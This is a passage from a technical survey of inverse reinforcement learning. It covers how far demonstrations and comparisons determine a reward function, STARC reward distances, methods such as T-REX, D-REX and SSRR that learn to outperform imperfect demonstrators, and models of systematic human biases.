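A noisily rational demonstrator leaves only potential shaping and redistribution undetermined, so the learner recovers the whole ranking of policies. This demonstrator is more informative than a perfect one because the frequency of their mistakes depends on how much reward the mistakes lose. With β = 1 and an advantage of 0.5 for the bench route, the demonstrator chooses that route on 62.2% of the trips on which they leave the gate directly for the bench or the door. The learner can calculate the advantage from this frequency, since ln(0.622/0.378) = 0.50. A perfect demonstrator takes the bench route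 every time, whether the advantage is 0.5 or 500, so the learner can't infer its size.

This benefit depends heavily on the exact formula and on unlimited data. If the advantage were 10, the person would choose the direct route about once in 22,000 trips, so a few hundred trips would look like perfect behaviour to a learner. Many other patterns of error don't reveal the size of a difference at all.

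In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) measured the remaining ambiguity. They studied a close relative of noisy rationality in which the person also values varying their actions. Rewards in their model depend on the state and the action, and the policy alone can't separate the reward for an action from the value of where it leads. The courtyard has six squares and four actions, so its reward function contains 24 numbers. The probabilities of the four actions in each square must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only three independent numbers per square, or 18 in total. That leaves six free numbers, one per square. Cao and colleagues proved that these can take any values, and that each choice of the six gives exactly one reward function that explains the behaviour.

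Comparisons can separate the original rewards from the shaped ones if the learner can ask about fragments of a trajectory. If it asks whether the move from bench to door is better than nothing happening, then with β = 1 the person answers yes 99.3% of the time under the original rewards and 0.7% of the time under the shaped ones. Comparisons of complete trips from the gate cannot separate them, because shaping lowers the return of every such trip by the same amount.

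| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined | Enough to rank all policies in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No, only to find a best one |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards nobody can reach | Yes |
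| Noisy comparisons of any fragments | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | Scaling and, in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always |

Error-free comparisons leave much of the reward function undetermined because they give only an order. If a person ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst, the learner doesn't know whether the middle one is better than an even chance of the best or the worst, which it needs to know whenever actions have random results. Asking people to compare gambles over outcomes would provide this information, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory implies.

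*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what a learner can infer from error-free comparisons and from optimal demonstrations. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward function strictly more than unlimited demonstrations, provided that the demonstrations don't already imply every ranking of trajectories. For instance, demonstrations never show which of two poor routes is worse. With only five pieces of feedback on a small grid, demonstrations did better, because each one implies many inequalities and a comparison implies only one. Comparisons caught up at 15 to 20 pieces. The proof treats a demonstration as a set of comparisons between trajectories, which suits tasks without random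 transitions. In a random environment, an optimal action can turn out badly, and the limits of error-free comparisons apply.

### Why harmless ambiguity does harm elsewhere

In the three-state task, a robot that learns the shaped rewards behaves perfectly at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.7, the direct route is better under the original rewards, by 4 to 3.5, but the bench is still better under the shaped rewards, by 2.5 to 1. The robot therefore chooses the bench and loses 0.5 under the original rewards.

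Redistribution causes similar trouble when the transitions change. The move that slips 20% of the time has an average reward of 1. A reward of −199 for success and 801 for a slip has the same average, so behaviour in that environment can't rule it out. If new tyres cut the chance of slipping to 19%, the true average is still 1, but the average under the alternative falls to −9. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the transitions differ, redistribution can give an action any average reward in the new environment. Redistribution is possible only when rewards depend on the outcome of a move. If they depend only on the state and action, the free number for each state that Cao and colleagues found remains.

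Larian and colleagues proved a limit that holds even when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the training courtyard has a lamp in every flower bed and none elsewhere. Any two trips then differ by the same amount in flowers as in lamps, so no demonstration, comparison, correction or emergency stop there can distinguish weights of −3 on flowers and 0 on lamps from weights of 0 on flowers and −3 on lamps. In a second courtyard with its lamps on the paving, the two sets of weights lead to different routes.

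Their theorem concerns all the differences in feature totals between possible trips in the first environment, and every combination of those differences. If the second environment has a difference outside this set, some wrong weights fit all the feedback the first could ever supply but conflict with feedback from the second. The proof finds a change to the weights that affects no comparison in the first environment (here, moving weight from flowers to lamps) and makes it large enough to reverse a preference in the second. More feedback from the first courtyard therefore cannot rule out these wrong weights, however varied it is. How serious the problem is depends on the layout. In one pair of small grids, all weights that fitted feedback from the first also fitted feedback from the second, but not the other way round, so it was safe to teach only in the first grid but not only in the second.

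### Observing the person in several environments

Amin and Singh distinguish between ambiguity that a further experiment could remove and ambiguity that comes only from the choice of units. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that happens to lie on a shortest path. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. Another maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which starts to narrow down their relative worth.

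They proved that an experimenter who can set the transitions freely needs few environments, assuming that the person is optimal and that rewards depend only on the state:

1. Pair up the states and let the person choose between the two in each pair. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between remaining there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
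3. Adjust α for each state according to the answer, halving the range of possible values each time.

For 100 states and a precision of 0.01 on a scale from worst to best, this takes about 21 environments. The method recovers the rewards to within that precision, except for their scale and an added constant. Amin and Singh call such control over someone's surroundings unrealistic, and also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. In that maze, where the largest reward was 10, the best method they tried with a single environment misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that the ambiguity remains when the person and the robot act together in only one environment.

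If the person is noisy in a known way, two environments can be enough. In the three-state task, let x be the reward for gate to door, y for gate to bench and z for bench to door. A noisily rational person with γ = 0.9 reveals that y + 0.9z − x = 0.5. A less patient person with the same rewards and γ = 0.7 reveals that y + 0.7z − x = −0.5. Subtracting gives 0.2z = 1, so z = 5 and x = y + 4. This rules out the shaped rewards, which have z = −5.

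Cao and colleagues proved that two discounts or two sets of transitions identify the reward function up to an added constant, if the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, in terms of shaping, that identification fails if one set of potentials in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped rewards. Because the amount of noise is known, Cao and colleagues' method also recovers the scale of the rewards, unlike Amin and Singh's. But when the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards.

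*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into one that a program can check. Two environments with n states each have 2n unknown state values, and each action in each state gives one linear equation. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if these equations leave exactly one degree of freedom.

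Rolland and colleagues also found a common case in which the reward function remains ambiguous even with data from any number of environments. It arises when part of the environment, such as the weather, customer demand or stock prices, changes independently of what the person does. If someone likes rain, nothing they do will show it, because none of their actions makes rain more likely. This ambiguity does no harm as long as the robot can't affect the weather either. They therefore give a weaker condition, under which data from two environments yield an optimal policy in a third even though the reward function remains ambiguous.

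### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Arora and Doshi object to comparing rewards directly, and their objection applies to Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The original and shaped rewards in the first table are 12.0 apart by this measure, although they rank every policy identically. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two functions that are only 0.13 apart, although they rank all policies in opposite order.

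Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid both errors. The name stands for standardised reward comparison, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose any fixed policy and replace the reward for each action by how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start.
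2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes scaling. If every entry is zero, leave it alone.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

If the fixed policy is "go straight to the door", both columns of the first table become 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.4, so the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 0. In general, the distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

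The distance also limits how much a robot can lose. Suppose it switches from one policy to another because the learned rewards favour the change. Skalse and colleagues proved that its loss under the true rewards is at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × STARC distance

where U is a constant for the environment. They proved a matching lower bound with a smaller constant: some switch that the learned rewards approve of, or are indifferent to, loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of returns. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

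In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random tasks with 32 states, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. The STARC distance did less well on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where it had to be estimated from samples. The estimate for a reward function and its shaped copy was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked four altered reward functions in the expected order, so they were usable for ranking but not as absolute values.

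Skalse and Abate restate the problem of transfer using a version of the distance that runs from 0 to 1. After unlimited data from a noisily rational person, every remaining reward function is at distance 0 from the true one in the same environment. If the transitions change in even one state, some of the remaining functions are at distance 1 from each other, the maximum. The same happens if the discount changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This is the worst case among the functions that fit the data, and the one a particular algorithm picks may be much better. In the slipping example, the disastrous alternative needed rewards of −199 and 801, which a learner designed to prefer small rewards would avoid. But that preference is the programmer's assumption, and the person's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

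## Learning to outperform the person who demonstrates

A robot that plans with a person's reward function should be able to do the task better than the person, who may be slow or clumsy. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) often fails at this because it looks for rewards under which the demonstrations score highly.

Suppose three equally long routes across the courtyard cross zero, one and two flower beds, and each bed crossed reduces the reward by 1. A person who makes occasional mistakes takes these routes on 40%, 40% and 20% of trips, crossing 0.8 beds on average. Because choosing at random would average 1 bed, Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method learns a penalty of 0.30 per bed. This is smaller than the true penalty of 1, but a robot that maximises the learned reward still crosses no beds and so outperforms the person.

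A worse driver crosses one flower bed on half the trips and two on the other half. The same method now learns a bonus of 0.83 per bed, and the robot crosses two beds every time. A robot trained with Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals, would cross 1.5 beds on average, the same as the driver. Neither method can infer that the driver was trying to avoid the flowers.

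*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a reward function that justifies the demonstrations from one that explains why some are better than others. If the driver adds that the trips across one flower bed went better than the trips across two, a learner can infer that driving over flowers is bad and take the route with no flower beds, which the driver never took.

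Other kinds of information can also let a learner outperform the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can do so if it knows which features are good and which are bad. They also describe two methods that use labelled failures. Grollman and Billard (2011) learned only from failed attempts at a task, but someone had to sort the failures by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) extended maximum-entropy IRL to look for a policy that matches the feature totals of successful demonstrations and avoids matching those of failed ones. Their method needs a label for every demonstration and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

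### Ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues' own method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), needs only a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It doesn't need to know which actions the demonstrator took, so video is enough. For Atari games it works as follows:

1. Take 12 ranked demonstrations, which form 66 pairs.
2. Cut about 6,000 pairs of short clips from them, each 50 to 100 observations long. Label the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. It must start at least as late in its game as the other clip, so that the learned reward tends to rise as the game progresses.
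3. Have a neural network give every observation a reward, and add up the rewards in each clip to get its total, R.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss below.
5. Train a policy by reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise the learned reward.

loss = − the sum, over all pairs, of log [exp(R(better)) ÷ (exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse)))]

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the better clip. In the courtyard, with one-bed trips ranked above two-bed trips, the loss for one pair is 1.19 if each bed adds 0.83 to the reward, 0.69 if beds don't affect the reward, and 0.31 if each bed subtracts 1. So a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations, is no longer among the best explanations. Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary supervised learning. Unlike many older IRL methods, the program doesn't have to plan the task again for each candidate reward function.

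T-REX depends on the assumption that whatever separates poor play from mediocre play also separates mediocre play from excellent play. Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games. They took demonstrations from an RL program at different stages of its training, ranked them by their true scores, and hid the on-screen score from the reward network. In a second test, they replaced the true rankings with the judgements of online workers. Six workers compared each pair of videos, and the most common answer became the label.

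| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' labels | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

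With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These results are from the best of three training runs. With the workers' labels, it still beat the best demonstration in five games. The labels were between 63% and 88% accurate, except on Enduro, where they were little better than guesses and the policy scored almost nothing.

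Some of the successes depended little on an accurate reward function. On Q*bert the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, but the RL algorithm happened to find a way to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. On Pong the learned reward was higher for long, close games. This was enough to improve on −6, but it isn't the aim of Pong. On Hero, where the player must navigate a maze while rescuing people and destroying enemies, T-REX scored zero.

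The results with human players follow a similar pattern. For each of five games, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 recordings of novice play by score. T-REX beat the best novice on Q*bert (scoring 6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It lost on Ms Pacman, and on Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 against 2,600. Both games involve mazes and several objectives at once.

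An earlier method that combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons, collected while the policy trained, beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. That doesn't show that T-REX is better, because the earlier method's demonstrations scored on average 38 times as high as T-REX's and were much harder to beat.

T-REX's results on simulated robots also varied. A two-legged robot crawled at most 12.5 units in the demonstrations, and T-REX produced a policy that still crawled, but faster, covering 46.9 units. For a four-legged robot, the best demonstration covered 54.6 units, while T-REX's policy covered only 7.3.

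### Rankings made from noise

Ranking takes effort, and many existing datasets have no rankings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate rankings without asking anyone. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), has four steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Run the clone with increasing amounts of noise, replacing a larger and larger share of its actions with random ones.
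3. Rank every trajectory above those with more noise.
4. Apply T-REX to these rankings.

The learner infers that crashes are bad if they become more common as the noise rises, and it learns to ignore the colour of the sky if that stays the same at every noise level. Brown and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the clone worse, which they call a weak assumption. The bad driver in the courtyard violates it because noise lowers that driver's average from 1.5 beds towards 1. D-REX would therefore rank the trips with more flowers higher and conclude that flowers are good, a mistake that a human ranking would avoid.

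The same paper gives a condition under which a learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. It applies to any method that learns a reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > F + 2E ÷ (1 − γ)

Here E is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and F is the largest difference between the learned policy and the best policy in any feature's total. With γ = 0.9 and rewards that are wrong by at most 0.05, the last term is 1. The learner is then guaranteed to outperform a demonstrator who falls 1.25 short of the best return if F is below 0.25. With γ = 0.99 the last term is 10, so the guarantee holds only for a far worse demonstrator.

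So the condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor and the learned reward is accurate, but nobody can check whether it holds without the true reward function. Rankings help by making E smaller. Brown and colleagues proved that each random comparison halves the range of possible weights on average, so about seven comparisons remove 99% of that range. But the comparisons that D-REX generates aren't random, so the theorem doesn't show that they work as well.

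In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX outperformed standard imitation methods and could significantly surpass the demonstrator. It was the first method to do so without rewards, rankings or other human help beyond the demonstrations.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) identified a weakness in how D-REX uses its rankings. The loss uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. With three trajectories, it puts the return of the middle one exactly halfway between the other two. If the other two have 0% and 100% noise, the middle one therefore gets the same return whether it has 1% noise or 50%.

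To measure how noise affects performance, Chen and colleagues added it to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks. Performance fell along an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness depended on the task. Fitted S-shaped curves explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for D-REX's assumption.

Their method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), uses the curve in three stages:

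1. Learn a first reward function and policy with adversarial IRL, in which the reward function learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour while the policy learns to score well on it. Run the policy at many noise levels and score the results with this first reward function.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve to those scores, which smooths out their errors.
3. Train a second reward function to give each trajectory the return that the curve predicts for its noise level.

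The first reward function is reliable only for behaviour like that of the policy it was trained against. Chen and colleagues therefore also add noise during adversarial training, so that the reward function learns from worse behaviour. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards on three simulated robots.

| Robot | SSRR | D-REX, with SSRR's noisy trajectories | D-REX, with a clone |
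|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.845 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.023 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.621 |

On the Hopper, most of the improvement came from the better trajectories, not the curve. SSRR itself scored only −0.050 there when it used a clone. On the Ant, most of the improvement came from the curve. SSRR's final policies earned 263% to 341% of the demonstrations' average return, compared with 139% to 189% for D-REX. In both cases, the experimenters used the true rewards to pick the best of five learned reward functions, then trained the policy on it.

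With SSRR, a real robot arm also learned to hit topspin shots in table tennis from five deliberately weak demonstrations. The robot's returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's and had more spin. These measurements cover only successful strokes, and about a quarter of the robot's attempts failed.

SSRR still assumes that noise makes behaviour worse, and its curve comes from a reward function that adversarial IRL learned from the flawed demonstrations. The evidence for the S shape comes from well-trained policies, but SSRR starts from poor ones. A bad enough demonstrator could mislead SSRR in the same way it could mislead D-REX.

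### Demonstrators with known skill gaps

Rankings and noise levels order the demonstrations by quality. If the learner is also given a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with optimal behavior, it can rule out any reward function under which a demonstrator would lose more than that. This approach works with the *feasible reward set*, all the reward functions consistent with the data, and doesn't need a formula for how people make mistakes.

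Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, assume one optimal expert and several weaker ones. The learner knows the most that each weaker expert's return can fall below the optimal expert's. In the earlier example, a person who always goes by way of the bench might value the direct route at 4 or at −400. Suppose a second person takes the direct route, and the learner knows that this person's return is at most 1 below the first person's. The direct route can then be at most 1 worse than the bench route, which rules out −400.

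The weaker expert is useful because they do something the stronger expert never does. They would add nothing if they behaved exactly like the stronger expert, or if the limit on their loss were as large as the biggest loss possible in the task. The limit is also less informative about actions they rarely take, because someone who takes a bad action on one visit in ten could lose 10 each time and still lose only 1 on average.

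Poiani and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, estimating the smaller set never takes less data than estimating the set for one expert, and can take much more if the weaker experts choose some actions with low probability. They also proved that sampling every state and action equally often is close to optimal when the gaps are small. The paper contains no experiments.

However, if the data include an optimal expert, the learner cannot outperform the best demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far their return falls short of the best possible, and the learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

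Suppose a route has two junctions. At each one, the better turn is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. One demonstrator, Ann, always turns left at the first junction and chooses at random at the second. Another, Ben, chooses at random at the first junction and always turns left at the second. Both have a declared limit of 0.5.

| Better turns | Ann's average loss | Ben's average loss | Within both limits? |
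|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Left, right | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Right, left | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Right, right | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |

Only "left, left" remains. A robot that turns left twice earns 2, while Ann and Ben average 1.5 each. Ranking Ann and Ben would not help here, because they are equally good.

The conclusion depends heavily on the limits. If both were 1.5, all four possibilities would survive, and if both were 0.4, none would. Kim and colleagues assume that no limit is low enough to exclude a correct reward function. Under that assumption, each new demonstrator either leaves the set unchanged or shrinks it. The set shrinks exactly when, under some surviving reward function, the newcomer would lose more than their declared limit.

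They then prove two bounds on how much the truly best policy can lose under any surviving reward function:

- If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy, the loss is at most the difference between how often the two visit each state and action, plus the mixture's average declared limit.
- If no demonstrator is close to optimal, the loss can still be small, provided that together they expose every seriously wrong reward function. For each such function there must be a demonstrator who loses nearly their full limit under some correct reward function, and whom the best policy beats by more under the wrong function than under the correct one. The wrong function then pushes that demonstrator over the limit.

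These bounds ensure that the best policy scores well under every surviving reward function, but bad policies may score well too. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies any upper limit on losses. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the surviving function that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline, such as random behaviour. Like D-REX, this method relies on the demonstrators being better than the baseline.

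Their main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which carries the traveller to another square. In the harder version, each demonstrator knows about only one portal. The measure is how much the truly best policy loses under the learned reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the loss for maximum-entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The experimenters gave every demonstrator the same limit of 0.1.

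They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the rest. With demonstrations from all five, the model scored the correct solution above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. They tested only the learned scores and did not train a policy on them.

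Maximum-entropy IRL does badly here because it favours whatever the demonstrators do most often. If enough drivers who always turn right join Ann and Ben, it will learn that right is better. Kim and colleagues proved that this failure can occur even when one demonstrator is almost optimal. In the set-based method, a driver whose declared limit is the maximum possible loss has no influence, however many trips they make.

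They proved a similar result for T-REX-style ranking, but the example is less convincing. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two usually take the second-best, and all three rank above a fourth who takes the worst. The method gives all the reward to the second-best action because more comparisons favour it. But the example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two mediocre ones. A complete ranking would include them and correct the error.

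In practice, the limits are usually unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, instead estimate each demonstrator's skill from the data. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions. Their program learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to sort actions into two groups and estimate the proportions. It then trains a policy with a reward that rises with the estimated probability that an action belongs to the good group.

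The data alone can't show which group is the good one, so the method needs an expert to label at least one example. In simulated control tasks, it did about as well as methods trained only on the good actions, even when good actions made up 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data. The method assumes that demonstrators share the same bad behaviour, but real people may make different kinds of mistakes.

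### Demonstrators who are still learning

If a single demonstrator improves with practice, the order of its demonstrations can also serve as a ranking. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots with demonstrations sorted by when an RL algorithm had produced them during its training. On the HalfCheetah, three sets of demonstrations whose best attempts covered 13, 45 and 90 units produced policies that travelled 51, 55 and 155 units. True rankings gave similar results. Both kinds of ranking failed with the better set of demonstrations for the Ant. A person who gets tired or tries something new would produce a less reliable order than the RL algorithm did.

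*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can prove about a demonstrator who is still learning, when the observer sees the demonstrator's actions but not their rewards. The paper considers two assumptions about how the demonstrator improves, and its results are purely theoretical.

The weaker assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning their average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. A robot watching the learner can then do nearly as well with a simple rule. It gives a reward of 1 to the learner's latest action and 0 to everything else, so the robot repeats that action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner loses at most 100 over 10,000 choices, the robot loses at most 101. In a task with several states, the robot repeats the learner's latest action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states. However, this rule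 only brings the robot to the learner's level.

Nothing more is possible in general, because a learner may happen to choose the best action from the start and never try another. Like any perfect demonstrator, such a learner doesn't show how much worse the other actions are.

The stronger assumption is that the learner chooses by the noisy-rationality formula, with a known β, and that their estimates of value converge on the truth. The observer can then infer the values from how often the learner takes each action. Suppose a viewer enjoys thrillers 1 unit more than comedies, with β = 1, but for the first 100 films thinks the two are equally good. After that, the viewer picks thrillers 73% of the time. An observer who counts all the choices will estimate the difference at 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000, because the early choices make up a shrinking share of the total.

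The paper proves that the average error goes to zero in this way if the learner improves fast enough and keeps choosing every option. Options the learner rarely picks make the bound much looser. In tasks with several states, the observer recovers the long-run value of each action, up to a constant in each state, but learns little about states the learner seldom visits. The learner must also keep making noisy choices after their estimates become accurate.

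## Systematic human errors and how to model them

A demonstrator whose estimates converge on the truth eventually stops misleading an observer, but other errors persist because the demonstrator never discovers them.

Suppose the person choosing between a fast and a scenic route prefers the scenic route (so hypothesis 2 is true) but wrongly believes that route is closed. They take the fast route every time. For a learner that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, each fast trip is 3.3 times as likely under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 2. After ten trips, the odds are about 140,000 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis.

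Random slips don't have this effect. If the same person knew that both routes were open and chose noisily, they would take the scenic route on about seven trips in ten. Seven scenic trips and three fast ones give odds of about 9,300 to 1 in favour of the truth. Such errors are *noise* and average out as data accumulate. A *systematic bias* recurs in the same direction, so more data increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer. Lowering β only delays this. With β = 0.1, the learner needs 81 fast trips to reach the confidence it previously reached after ten.

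The learner does much better if its model of the person includes the possible mistake. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the person thinks the scenic route is closed, regardless of which route the person prefers.

| Fast trips in a row | Odds on hypothesis 1, noise only | Odds on hypothesis 1, false belief allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 4 | 115 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 |
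| 10 | 140,000 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 50 | 6 × 10²⁵ to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |

In the last column, the odds rise and then fall back to even. Someone who preferred the fast route and knew that both were open would still take the scenic one by mistake on 12% of trips. Fifty fast trips in a row therefore suggest the false belief, and someone with that belief would take the fast route whatever they preferred. The learner correctly ends up undecided, but only because a programmer anticipated this particular mistake.

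### Writing the bias into the human model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for false beliefs and temptation in the people it observes. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model of this person could predict their behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

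*Hyperbolic discounting* is one way to model temptation. Many people would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would also rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. The usual discount, γ^t, can't produce this reversal, because an extra day multiplies the value by γ whenever it comes. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes the $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person prefers to wait the extra day.

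Evans and colleagues' main example is a walk to lunch in a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of the same doughnut shop. For illustration, suppose the café meal is worth 14, the doughnuts are worth 6, and k = 1 with delays in minutes.

| Destination | Minutes away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café, by the road past the farther doughnut shop | 6 | 2.00 |
| Café, by a longer road | 7 | 1.75 |
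| Nearer doughnut shop | 3 | 1.50 |
| Farther doughnut shop | 4 | 1.20 |

A *naive* walker plans as if their later self will weigh things as they do now, and sets off for the café by the short road. At the doughnut shop, the café is worth only 4.67 because it is still two minutes away, while the doughnuts are worth the full 6, so the walker stops for doughnuts. A *sophisticated* walker foresees this and takes the longer road.

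The naive walk is a poor way to reach either kind of food, since a person who simply wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop. A noisy-rationality model can explain it only as a large mistake. A learner that knows the walker is naive can infer quite a lot from the same walk. If doughnuts are worth 6, the meal must be worth more than 10.5, or the walker would have gone to the nearer shop, and less than 18, or they would have resisted the doughnuts.

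The learner doesn't know in advance which type of walker it is watching, so it uses Bayes' rule to infer the walker's type, values, beliefs, k and amount of noise jointly. If the longer road also passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that the walker wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

The walkers were invented, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew the town and showed them two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people saw one walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds of explanation matched the program's top three, with false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation.

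In the last comparison, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café, and 54% of the people thought the walker did. A program that left temptation out of its model of humans inferred a preference for doughnuts. The almost even split among people is good evidence that they don't just count choices, but weak evidence that they share the program's conclusion. People could also share a mistaken theory of temptation, and Evans and colleagues ask for better standards than human judgement.

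A person can also be wrong about what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat clumsy control as sensible behaviour under mistaken beliefs about how the world responds. If someone believes that a robot's left and right controls are swapped, they will steer it into the flower bed while trying to avoid it, and a standard learner will infer that they like flowers. Reddy and colleagues' method has two stages:

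1. Watch the person do several tasks whose rewards are known. Find the beliefs about the effects of actions under which those actions would have been nearly optimal.
2. Watch the person do a task with an unknown reward, and run maximum-entropy IRL with those beliefs in place of the facts.

One task is not enough for the first stage, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did in that task. Several tasks with different goals rule out this explanation. It also helps to assume that the person expects only results that some action could really produce.

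On a simulated grid, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of such misguided demonstrators, but the two-stage method learned them accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together, without the known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program calculated that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It then replaced each command with one that would produce the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed significantly more often with this help, and their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results support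 the account of their errors, but the experiment didn't test whether the program could infer a reward function from real people.

### Biases as edits to the Bellman equation

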